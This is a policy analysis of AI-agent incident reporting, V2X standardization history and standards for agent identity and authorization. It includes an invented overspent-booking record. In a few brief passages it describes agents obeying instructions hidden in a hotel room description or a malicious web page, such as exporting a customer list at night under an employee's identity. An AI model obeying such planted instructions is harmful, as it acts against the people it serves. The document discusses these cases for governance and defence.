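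| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| SAFE draft (voluntary) | Unauthorized access, breach of confidential data, some near misses | Four business days | The exchange, as well as affected organizations | None announced |
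| OECD framework (voluntary) | None of its own | None | None of its own | No, a list of criteria |

So far, legislators have required companies to report failures, but not to export the logs in a common format. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could provide all of this in half a page. The Linux Foundation mentions machine-readable material, but is referring to policies and detection rules that SAFE might publish, not the incoming reports.

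The EU's draft form is more structured. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, and the date on which the company realized that it had to report. An authority can use these dates to check whether the report was on time. After a few hundred reports, it could work out how long providers usually take to notice a failure.

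Software can fill in fields like these from the log consistently and with little effort. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes an earlier design for reporting flaws in AI systems, which fills in some fields automatically and makes others optional. Optional fields probably bring in more reports but leave gaps in the data. Fields that require human judgment are the hardest to fill in, especially the kind of harm and its cause.

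Sources of incident data define "incident" differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Their own definition includes events that caused harm and events that nearly did, but not flaws, which are conditions that could lead to an incident. A failed attempt to break into a server is an incident under that definition, though even a successful attempt may not be one under SB 53. Adding up reports from both sources would therefore produce a total with very little meaning.

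EU law also splits the data by sector. When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only violations of fundamental rights. The provider would report a death through the separate system for medical devices. This spares providers from reporting twice, but anyone who wants to count deaths involving AI has to search in at least two places.

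### Delivery, secrets and blame

A provider reports an incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. If a company in Ireland runs an agent that makes a mistake for a German traveler at a Portuguese hotel, it isn't obvious which country that is. The national authority must pass the report to the Commission immediately, but neither the hotel nor other developers whose systems have the same flaw necessarily hear about it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents a system that lets anyone file a single report and routes it to everyone who needs it. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

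An agent's log can contain passport numbers, medical details, trade secrets and working passwords. SAFE's evidence list includes credentials, so a member that copied them into a report would create a second security problem. The member could instead send a fingerprint of each key, which shows whether two agents used the same key without revealing it. It could also replace a traveler's name with the same code throughout, so that readers can still link the events.

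However, redaction can remove the evidence of what caused a failure. Suppose a hotel's agent hides an instruction in a room description, and the booking agent obeys it. If the company blanks out free text to protect guests' privacy, the investigator sees the bad booking but not the instruction that caused it. It would be better to export the redacted record and keep the original under seal for an authority that needs it. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The EU already has a modest rule of this kind. A provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities, but it can then install the update without their approval.

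Fear of blame probably suppresses more reports than formatting problems do. SAFE has no formal safe harbor (legal protection for companies that disclose their own failures). Under the draft, as quoted in TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so members would not get an equivalent of the penalty waiver that protects pilots. The alliance is relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", though signing up to a draft is much easier than handing over the logs of one's own security breach.

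Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A regulator that wants both may need two systems. The EU is attempting both in one system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning for authorities and clear accountability for providers among the aims. A single system may work for deaths and serious injuries if they are hard enough to hide, but it is much less promising for near misses, which a company can easily keep to itself.

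GovAI suggests a trial of safe harbors for candid, early reports. A broad safe harbor could deprive injured people of the evidence they need. A narrower rule could bar regulators and courts from using the report itself against the company, but still let them demand the underlying log. This would make an honest account less risky for the company without giving it immunity for what its agent did.

### Learning from many reports

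Good coverage of incidents requires reports from several sources, as in aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% already received from other sources. An AI incident system that collects reports only from developers would lose this kind of cross-check. When a booking fails, for example, the hotel, the traveler and the payment company each see part of what happened.

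Existing AI incident databases collect reports from the public, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches news stories. Wei and Heim find that such databases lack industry support and often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. News stories cover strange or dramatic failures more than common ones.

Regulators can't calculate a failure rate, even from complete incident reports, unless companies also disclose how much their agents do. If one company reports 40 incidents in 200,000 sessions and another reports 10 in 5,000, the first has four times as many incidents but a tenth of the failure rate. Without session counts, the companies that report most carefully will look the most dangerous, so a common format should include the number of sessions or at least let a regulator ask for it.

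A database also can't make anyone fix a problem. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, corrective plans from developers, and checks that developers carried them out. The EU requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action, but GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons across the industry.

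### A record of an overspent booking

Suppose the traveler going to Lisbon this time lets the agent pay without final approval, and later finds a charge of 684 euros. A good export might contain the following invented record.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Incident June 3, detection June 9 | The company noticed only when the traveler complained |
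| Agent and principal | Agent instance 7F2, acting for traveler T-18 | Which agent acted and for whom, without the traveler's name |
| Versions | Exact model, harness and settings | What to run again |
| Instruction | Three nights in Lisbon, no more than 600 euros | The limit applied to the whole stay |
| Permissions | Card limit of 1,000 euros, no approval needed | The payment system had no reason to stop the charge |
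| Message to the sub-agent, 14:00 | Three nights, up to 200 euros a night | The agent had turned the total into a nightly limit |
| Offer received, 14:01 | 198 euros a night, cleaning fee of 90 euros, total 684 euros | The agent had the full price before it paid |
| Written reasoning, 14:01 | "198 is under 200, so the offer fits" | A plausible explanation that needs testing |
| Payment, 14:02 | 684 euros, accepted | The hotel charged what it had quoted |
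| Human approval | None | Nobody checked the total |
| Harm | 84 euros over the limit | How much the traveler lost |
| Integrity | Log fingerprint deposited with an outsider at 15:00 | Whether anyone edited the entries later |

A standard record would be well worth having for a failure like this. With this record, an investigator can clear the hotel, which disclosed the fee, and the sub-agent, which found a room within the limit it received. The booking agent changed the limit and then paid a total that exceeded the original one. The company had also set the card limit at 1,000 euros when the traveler had said 600. It can fix that mistake by copying the traveler's limit into the payment permission, without changing the model.

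No current scheme would require the company to send the record. Travel booking isn't among the EU's high-risk uses, the loss is far below California's threshold, and the agent didn't enter any system without authorization. Lawmakers who want data on ordinary failures would need to lower the reporting threshold or give travelers a right to request the record.

The record also doesn't show why the agent changed the limit. The agent's written reasoning gives a reason, but Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish between a story that rationalizes an outcome afterward and an explanation that someone can test. To test the agent's explanation, the investigator needs to run the same version of the model, but doesn't need to see its weights. If the agent overspends in 60 of 200 reruns with the original instruction, but in only four of 200 when the instruction reads "600 euros in total, including fees",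 then the wording clearly affects the outcome. Detecting rarer failures takes many more runs. If the agent overspends once in 1,000 bookings, the chance of seeing no failure in 200 reruns is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%.

If the agent sends the sub-agent a different message during a rerun, the recorded reply no longer fits, so the investigator has to simulate the sub-agent or get the other company to run it.

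Some causes lie in the model's training. The developer may have scored the training bookings for completion and hardly at all for price. Reruns could show that the agent is careless about fees, but only the training records could show that the developer had rewarded the carelessness. Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities access to training data and, if tests and documents prove insufficient, to source code, but only for high-risk systems, which do not include the booking agent.

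## V2X standards for communication between vehicles

Vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, consists of short radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other, roadside equipment and other road users to prevent crashes. Regulators in the US and the EU each tried and failed to standardize it by law. Their attempts are a close precedent for interface mandates on AI, because the US proposal would have prescribed the messages that cars exchange and let manufacturers decide how cars respond to them.

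### Messages and certificates

An equipped car broadcasts a "basic safety message" about ten times a second, with its position, speed, heading and brake status. Software in any equipped car nearby can use the message to work out whether the two cars are about to collide. The radios reach at least 300 meters, nearly double the range of some onboard sensors, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the proposal for a US mandate. Two cars driving toward each other at 50 km/h would cover that distance in about 11 seconds, long enough for each to send more than 100 messages.

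The main advantage of V2X over cameras and radar is that it does not need a clear line of sight, as the industry association ITS America (2023) explains. Its radio signals can get around a corner or past the truck in front. A driver turning left may not see an oncoming car behind a stopped bus, but the driver's car can still receive the oncoming car's messages.

The receiver also needs to know that a message is genuine, because otherwise anyone with a radio could send a false braking warning and make real cars brake. Each car signs its messages with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. The receiver checks the certificate with the authority's public key, then checks the signature with the car's public key. The signature check fails if anyone has altered the message on the way.

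A permanent certificate would let anyone with enough receivers track a car. The US design, the Security Credential Management System, instead gives each car a stock of certificates that don't identify the car or its owner, and the car switches between them every few minutes. One organization confirms that the car's radio belongs to the system, and another issues the certificates without learning which car will use them. Neither organization alone can link a certificate to a car. If a radio sends false data, the organizations can combine their records and publish a value that lets other cars recognize and ignore all of its certificates.

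The privacy protection is partial. NHTSA's proposal would have kept names, addresses and vehicle identification numbers out of the messages, but someone with a dense network of receivers could still track a car even after it changed certificates. A valid signature also doesn't show that a message is accurate, since a car with a faulty speed sensor would send the wrong speed with a valid signature. NHTSA wanted cars to detect and report such messages. Credentials for AI agents can likewise show who sent a message but not whether it is accurate.

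### A mandate that required no response

On January 12, 2017, NHTSA published a proposal that would have required every new light vehicle to send and receive vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages. Manufacturers could have used the incoming data to warn the driver or apply the brakes, or they could have ignored it. The proposal is therefore the purest interface mandate in this comparison.

NHTSA considered requiring two safety applications as well. Intersection movement assist warns a driver who is about to enter a junction when another car is coming from the side, and left turn assist warns a driver who is about to turn across oncoming traffic. The agency decided against requiring them because performance requirements and test procedures for both were still at an early stage. It expected competition between manufacturers to produce good applications once all cars were sending the same data.

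Even this mandate would have regulated some of the car's internal design. Manufacturers would have had to put a firewall between the radio and the car's other systems, store the secret keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and make the car able to receive software updates over the air.

Leaving the response open also made the benefits hard to predict, because, as NHTSA acknowledged, the radios "would improve safety only indirectly". Its estimates assumed that manufacturers would voluntarily add both applications about as quickly as they had adopted other advanced safety technology. On that assumption, the agency projected the following for 2051, 30 years after the rule took effect:

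| Estimate for 2051 | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Crashes prevented | 424,901 to 594,569 |
| Lives saved | 955 to 1,321 |
| Value of the benefits | $53 billion to $71 billion |
| Total cost | $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion |
| Cost per new vehicle | $135 to $301 |

The estimated benefits are at least ten times the costs, so they could be much too high and still exceed the costs. But buyers would have paid for the radios from the start, and cumulative benefits would not have exceeded cumulative costs until between 2029 and 2032. If manufacturers had ignored the messages, buyers would have paid almost as much for no benefit. The estimate also left out the value of the radio spectrum to other users, which later proved very important.

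### The adoption arithmetic

A V2V radio helps only if the other car has one too. If a share p of cars has radios and cars meet at random, the chance that both cars in an encounter have one is p². V2V therefore covers 1% of encounters at 10% adoption, 25% at 50% adoption, and half at about 71% adoption.

The first driver to buy a V2X radio gets no benefit, because no other vehicle has one to communicate with. Once a share p of vehicles have radios, a new buyer is covered in a share p of encounters, and the purchase gives the same amount of extra coverage to the equipped drivers the buyer meets. The buyer therefore receives only about half of the benefit the purchase creates. Economists call this a network externality, and NHTSA cited it as a reason to expect too few people to buy the radios voluntarily.

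Cars also last a long time, so adoption is slow even under a mandate. The table assumes that drivers replace 6% of all cars each year, and compares a mandate with a market in which a quarter of new cars have radios.

| Years after the start | Share of cars with radios, mandate | Encounters covered, mandate | Share of cars with radios, voluntary | Encounters covered, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
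| 5 | 30% | 9% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% | 15% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 90% | 81% | 22.5% | 5.1% |

The mandate puts radios in four times as many cars and covers 16 times as many encounters, because both cars in an encounter need one. This is the best argument for a mandate, and it explains why NHTSA rejected an "if equipped" rule like the one it uses for crash recorders. A crash recorder works on its own, so carmakers had reasons to install it without a mandate.

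Low adoption limits coverage less in some settings. A local program that equips a city's taxis and buses can achieve good coverage even when national adoption is low, because these vehicles meet each other often. On roads with roadside equipment, coverage grows in proportion to p, the share of cars equipped, because a car can benefit without another equipped car nearby.

### Two radios and one band

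The US set aside spectrum for communication between vehicles long before anyone proposed requiring its use. Congress authorized the work in a 1998 transportation act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023). The following year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, reserved 75 megahertz around 5.9 gigahertz for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a radio technology derived from Wi-Fi. Progress was slow, but in 2013 the trade magazine ITS International still reported a projection that factory-fitted DSRC could reach 30% market penetration in the US by 2024.

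Cellular V2X, or C-V2X, then emerged as a rival to DSRC. It comes from mobile phone standards, but cars can use it to communicate directly, without a cell tower. It can carry the same safety messages in the same band, but a DSRC radio can't decode its signal. NHTSA's proposal allowed other radios only if they could also communicate with DSRC radios, so a car with only C-V2X would not have complied.

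The proposal came out eight days before a change of administration. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *V2V Mandate Nixed* welcomed an Associated Press report that the Department of Transportation would not issue the rule, and quoted an estimate that the rule would cost $108 billion over the long term. But the department did not formally withdraw the proposal for years, which left manufacturers without a clear answer.

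In November 2020 the FCC opened the lower 45 megahertz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and required V2X in the remaining 30 megahertz to move to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) lists three main reasons for the change: the DSRC services had not materialized in 20 years, other technologies or frequencies could provide the safety features, and more spectrum for Wi-Fi would bring large public benefits. ITS America and an association of state highway officials sued over the loss of the 45 megahertz, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. In 2024 the FCC also turned down carmakers who asked for the spectrum back.

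NHTSA withdrew its proposal on November 20, 2023. In its Federal Register notice (2023), the agency attributed the decision to the new protocol and the changed spectrum rules, since all the technical requirements in the proposal were based on DSRC. It did not cite opposition from industry, and most of the organizations that had commented supported a mandate. Most of the more than 350 individuals who commented were worried about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields.

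Companies that wanted to install C-V2X still had to ask for waivers, because the detailed rules for the band described DSRC. The FCC granted the first of the recent waivers in April 2023 and adopted permanent rules in November 2024. Under those rules, the remaining DSRC roadside units must shut down after December 14, 2026.

The FCC requires V2X radios to use a cellular standard but does not specify which release. Autotalks, a maker of V2X chips, told the agency that radios built to three successive releases could not communicate with each other, and asked it to name the permitted releases. T-Mobile replied that naming releases would quickly make the rules outdated. Instead of naming any, the FCC said that it "expects" the industry to make all equipment interoperable. US law therefore does not guarantee that two cars with permitted radios can communicate, although this was the main reason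 for having a standard.

### Europe's rejected standard

The European Commission adopted a V2X regulation on March 13, 2019. It set minimum requirements so that V2X equipment would work together, but it would not have required carmakers to install any. The regulation selected a Wi-Fi standard that carmakers favored, according to Telecompaper's *EU states back mobile industry objections to Commission connected car standards* (2019). Transport Commissioner Violeta Bulc argued that Wi-Fi was readily available and could help reduce the 25,000 deaths a year on Europe's roads, as Mobile Europe's *Members states reject European Commission’s choice of Wi-Fi for connected cars* reported.

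The regulation was a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments voting in the Council of the EU object. Parliament let it through in April. The mobile industry then campaigned against it, and GSMA's open letter *Europe should avoid a false start on C-ITS* (2019) complained that it ignored newer technologies. Germany and Spain wanted a larger role for cellular radio, according to Eurosmart's *Diplomats of the Council reject the Intelligent transport system delegated act*.

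Opposition grew quickly. The Council of the European Union's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019) records that on June 26 seven countries intended to object, four supported the regulation, and many were still undecided. Twenty-one countries opposed it by July 4, and the Council formally objected on July 8, as Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019) reported. 5GAA (2019), an association of carmakers, telecoms companies and chipmakers that promotes cellular V2X, called the result a clear signal of support for "technology neutrality". But a neutral rule would not have solved the basic problem that cars with different radios can't exchange messages.

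### Deployment in 2026

The US is still largely at the demonstration stage. In July and August 2026, teams in Texas and Utah demonstrated warnings about red-light violations and traffic signals that change to let emergency vehicles through, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*. Some carmakers' own vehicles took part, showing that the roadside equipment could work with factory-installed radios as well as add-on units.

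Europe has more equipped cars, even though its regulation failed. Traffic Technology Today reported that Juan Alamo of Toyota, speaking at a conference in April 2026, put the number at 2.5 million, along with about 3,000 roadside units. Volkswagen probably built most of these cars, since eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* puts its total at about 2.3 million. Volkswagen uses a Wi-Fi standard, so the type of radio that the Council declined to write into law is the most common on European roads.

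About 1% of the EU's roughly 250 million cars have V2X, so only about one encounter in 10,000 involves two equipped cars. Volkswagen's customers probably benefit more from roadside equipment than from other cars, because a single equipped car can receive its warnings. Volkswagen Group's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports that Germany's motorway operator has equipped more than 1,000 roadworks trailers and that Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network.

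China has the most ambitious government program. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts 20 cities with full coverage and more than 11,000 roadside units, but fewer than 30 mass-produced models with C-V2X. It puts vehicle penetration at around 4% in 2025. This is probably a share of new cars rather than of all cars on the road, because ResearchInChina (2025) reports 2.21% of new passenger cars for 2024. ResearchInChina expects more than 8% by 2028, while TechInsights expects about 25% by 2030, but only if the government tightens its mandates.

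### Why the mandates failed

One explanation is that regulators chose a radio too early. The FCC named DSRC in 1999, and NHTSA built its proposal around it just as an alternative was emerging. If the rule had taken effect on schedule, every new light vehicle from 2023 would have carried a DSRC radio. Alamo said that cars last 11 to 16 years, so newer models would have had to support the old radio until the late 2030s. This technology lock-in is the best argument against an early mandate.

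But lock-in may have been better than what happened instead, because an adequate radio in every car could easily save more lives than a better one in almost none. Choosing a technology early did the most harm by giving companies with a rival product a reason to fight the rule before enough cars had radios to make reversing it expensive.

The opposite explanation is that regulators waited too long. Eighteen years passed between the allocation of the spectrum and NHTSA's proposal, and for most of that time DSRC had no serious rival. Ralf Weber, a director at the chipmaker Qualcomm, gave a similar example at the April conference. The technology for eCall, Europe's automatic emergency call system for cars, was ready in 2008, but the mandate didn't arrive until 2018, when Weber considered it already outdated. He wants regulations to include a "state of the art" clause that lets the technology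 evolve. Qualcomm sells cellular chips and so has an interest in that flexibility, but the dates support his complaint about delay.

The value of the spectrum to others explains the FCC's decision in 2020 better than it explains the previous 20 years. Hogan Lovells' *Allowing unlicensed use in the 5.9 GHz band* describes growing demand for Wi-Fi as a motive, and NHTSA made the V2V mandate look cheaper than it was by not counting the spectrum as a cost. Still, the FCC would have found it much harder to take the spectrum if millions of cars had been using it.

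Cameras and radar probably did more to weaken the case for V2X. At 10% adoption, at least one car has sensors in 19% of two-car encounters (1 − 0.9²), while both cars have V2X radios in only 1%. The first buyer of a car with automatic emergency braking gets most of the benefit immediately, and carmakers agreed in 2016 to make it standard without waiting for a mandate. Sensors still can't see around corners, and NHTSA's estimates concentrated on crashes that sensors could not prevent, but sensors reduced the number of crashes left for V2X to prevent.

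China's government backed cellular V2X, reserved spectrum for it and paid for roadside equipment, yet few carmakers installed the radios. A dispute over radios or a loss of spectrum therefore can't be the whole explanation for low adoption. The lack of useful partners and the competition from sensors would have held back adoption anyway, and carmakers had little reason to go first because no rule required them to install radios. Weber made the same point about the industry in general: "As long as we don’t have a real business case, no one is interested."

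The message has lasted better than the other parts of the standard. NHTSA proposed the same message content whatever radio carried it, and US C-V2X equipment still uses the basic safety message developed for DSRC. Legislators could fix the content in law and update the radio requirements separately, but someone would still have to choose a radio that all cars share. ITS America (2025) also supports connections through ordinary mobile networks and cloud services. With these connections, a server could translate between incompatible formats, although this adds delay and depends on network coverage.

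Developers of AI agents can usually add a second communication protocol with a software update, while replacing the radios in millions of cars would be extremely expensive. A poor early choice of protocol should therefore do less lasting damage with AI agents than with cars, unless thousands of services come to depend on it and their operators refuse to change.

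## Identifying AI agents to the services they use

A V2X certificate lets a car prove that it belongs to the system without revealing who owns it. A hotel that receives a booking request from an AI agent usually needs to know more, such as which company runs the agent, who it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. Existing standards can mostly provide this information when one agent deals with one service, but they fail when the agent passes part of the job to another company's agent.

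### Four things an identifier can name

*AI Identity*, a survey of the field by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), distinguishes four types of identity and warns that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. The table adapts these types to the Lisbon booking.

| What the identifier names | In the booking | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The trained model behind the agent | A fingerprint of the weights | How the travel company has configured the model |
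| Software product | The company's booking agent, with its instructions and tools | A signed description, or a web address the company controls | Which of many running copies sent the request |
| Running instance | The copy that is handling this traveler's session | A short-lived certificate from the company's own servers | What the copy will do next |
| Principal | The traveler | A token that records the traveler's permission | Whether the agent understood the traveler's wishes |

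The hotel may need any of these, depending on its problem. It can slow down an agent that sends thousands of searches if it knows the product. It needs to know the instance to trace a disputed booking, and the principal to settle who gets a refund. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) adds that a service may not need to identify the agent at all for some purposes.

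The model is the hardest of the four to identify from outside, because the hotel never sees the weights. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put a fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. The hotel would still have to trust whoever computed the fingerprint. A law requiring this would also substantially regulate the system's internals, since a developer would need a new identity document after every update.

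Even a perfect identifier doesn't show that an agent has permission for what it asks. Flanagan notes that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. Conversely, a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, much as a hotel can accept a prepaid voucher from a stranger. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with flawless credentials can still go outside its mandate a moment after the check, for example because it read a malicious instruction on a web page.

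### A signed request

Websites have long recognized automated visitors by the name the software gives itself, which anyone can copy, and by their network addresses, which cloud customers share and exchange. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that adds a digital signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that became a published standard in February 2024. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. With this protocol, the Lisbon booking would begin as follows:

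1. The travel company creates a private key and publishes the matching public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent asks the hotel for a room and attaches three extra lines to the request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and when it expires, and the address of the directory.
3. The hotel fetches the public key and checks the signature. A company that filters the hotel's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this on its behalf.
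4. If the signature is valid, the hotel can log, limit or block requests under that directory address.

The address is the identifier, so the hotel can still recognize the travel company after the company replaces its key. The two companies don't need to have dealt with each other before. The travel company can also publish a "Signature Agent Card", a format that Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose in *Registry and Signature Agent card*, to state the agent's purpose and how many requests sites should expect from it. A registry can then list the addresses of many such agents.

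A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that directory signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it is authorized.

The signature can also cover very little of the request. At a minimum, it covers the hotel's domain name and the directory address, but not the page the agent requests or the body of the request, where a booking would normally put the dates and the price. Anyone who obtained a copy of the signature could therefore reuse it for a different booking at the same hotel until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before. An agent can also sign the page address and a fingerprint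 of the body. Meunier and Major left the fingerprint optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A mandate for agents that spend money should require the fingerprint, or an agent could pass the conformance test with a signature that doesn't cover the details of the purchase.

### Permission from the traveler

Most services would use OAuth to handle permission. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act on a person's account at another without the person's password. It is nearly two decades old and already handles tasks such as giving an app access to a calendar (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). If the traveler has an account with the hotel chain and agrees to let the agent use it, the chain issues a token, a small piece of data that the agent presents with its requests.

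The easy but careless way to do this is to let the agent use the traveler's token. The chain's records would then show that the traveler made the booking. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security company's blog post, gives the example of a malicious web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., while every log attributes the activity to a legitimate employee.

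OAuth token exchange, a standard since January 2020, avoids this. The agent presents its own credential together with the traveler's token and receives a new token that names the traveler in one field and the agent in another. Companies have been slow to use the idea. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

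The traveler may be asleep when a good offer arrives. Another extension, CIBA, lets the agent request approval through the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the traveler's phone and issues a token only after the traveler accepts. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can work for agents that act much faster than people can answer, though it seems fine for one hotel booking. OAuth helps less if the traveler has no account with the hotel. The payment authorization then has to carry the permission, as in the Mastercard demonstration.

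Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026), a draft with no formal standing, would tie the token to the agent's key, so that a thief would need both. A single signed request would then carry both the agent's identity and its permission.

### Where the hand-over breaks

Within one company, passing work to a sub-agent is fairly manageable because the company can use workload identity, which gives each running program its own credential. In SPIFFE, the leading framework, a server issues a credential after checking facts about the program, such as its software image and the cloud machine it runs on. The credentials are short-lived, and another program on the same machine can't simply ask for one. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block already uses SPIFFE and OAuth together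 in production.

In the Lisbon booking, however, the sub-agent belongs to another company. Each hand-over should narrow the permission, so the sub-agent might be allowed to search and negotiate but not pay. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace the permission back to the traveler. The hotel has no prior reason to trust the identity provider that vouches for the sub-agent, and it can't verify that the first agent delegated the job.

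The companies also lack a common vocabulary for limits. In the overspent booking, a limit of 200 euros a night looked equivalent to the traveler's limit of 600 euros in total, but it allowed a charge of 684 euros including the cleaning fee. Software can't reject a permission that has become broader as it was passed along unless all the companies express totals, fees and dates in the same terms.

Web Bot Auth doesn't fill the gap. A request can carry two signatures, with the sub-agent's covering the first agent's. This is evidence that both agents took part, but Meunier and Major rule out reading it as delegation or consent. For now, it is probably safest for the sub-agent to find the room and the first agent to book it with the traveler's token, so that the chain of delegation has only one step.

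### Logging and revocation

The directory address in the hotel's log identifies the travel company but not the session. As *Who Owns This Agent?* explained, the vendor has no efficient way to find the right session. An easy remedy would be for the agent to include a random reference number for each session in the signed parts of the request, which the draft allows but doesn't require. The hotel could quote the number in a complaint without learning the traveler's name.

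If something goes wrong, the traveler may want to cancel the agent's permission, while the travel company may need to cancel a stolen key. Permission is easier to cancel than a key because tokens can expire quickly, and in some designs the agent never holds the real credential. In those designs, a "token vault" stores the credential and gives the agent only a reference, which the vault can disable at once.

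Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke keys. The travel company can delete a stolen key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its stored copy. In Meunier and Major's example, sites may keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could keep signing requests for up to a day. The thief could gain more time by knocking the directory offline, because a site that can't reach the directory must not treat the failure as a deletion. Without that rule, a directory outage would cut off every honest agent that relied on it. The US design for V2X, by contrast, included a way to revoke a bad radio's certificates.

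### The state of the standards

None of the main documents on agent identity from 2026 is clearly binding. Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose internet standards are voluntary. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began using it within two months. An IETF working group adopted the draft only on September 1, 2026, and the current version expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

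At the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, engineers were still discussing basic questions. Flanagan describes a joint session of the OAuth and workload identity groups on how loosely OAuth has distinguished between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Another session, called AUDIT, covered how to trace delegated actions. The IETF agenda set aside 30 minutes to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group and barred presentations of solutions. A common audit trail across companies is therefore probably years away.

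The most ambitious IETF draft, AIMS, combines workload identity with OAuth. When Otsuka and colleagues examined it in April, it was an individual submission whose security section still read "TODO Security". *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that it has since moved into the workload identity group, and that two unrelated proposals for agent authorization are both called AAuth. A legislature requiring a delegation protocol today would have to pick one of several unfinished drafts. That would roughly repeat the mistake US regulators made with DSRC, with even less field experience.

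In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project with five areas of interest:

- identifying agents so that systems can tell them from people
- authorizing what they may do
- linking them to the users who delegate access
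- logging their actions
- tracking the data and prompts that influence those actions.

The paper imposes no duties. It is meant to lead to a practice guide with worked examples, and the first phase covers only agents inside organizations. Booth and colleagues explicitly exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind the hotel has to deal with. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In an August blog post, NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

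China has gone further, at least in its published standards. On June 26, 2026, its market regulator released a national standard for "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection", whose seven parts include rules for agents' identity codes. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that state television described the aim as a unified identity management framework for all AI agents. Cao calls the standard a "guideline", which suggests that compliance is voluntary. But China can make national standards mandatory, as it did with its standard for labeling AI-generated content, so the identity codes could become a legal requirement without much further technical work.

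The April survey by Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines, and found that none covers an agent's whole identity lifecycle, from issuing credentials to accounting for what the agent did. They rated only workload identity as production-ready. They conclude that closing the gaps will take foundational research as well as more engineering. This seems too pessimistic about delegation, which mainly needs a common format and agreement on whom to trust. It is more convincing about intent, since no credential can show why an agent is about to act.

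### Agents that don't identify themselves

One objection to identifiers is that bad actors won't sign their requests. Meunier and Major accept this and say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. A fraudster can leave requests unsigned, or sign them and move to a new address after a site blocks the old one.

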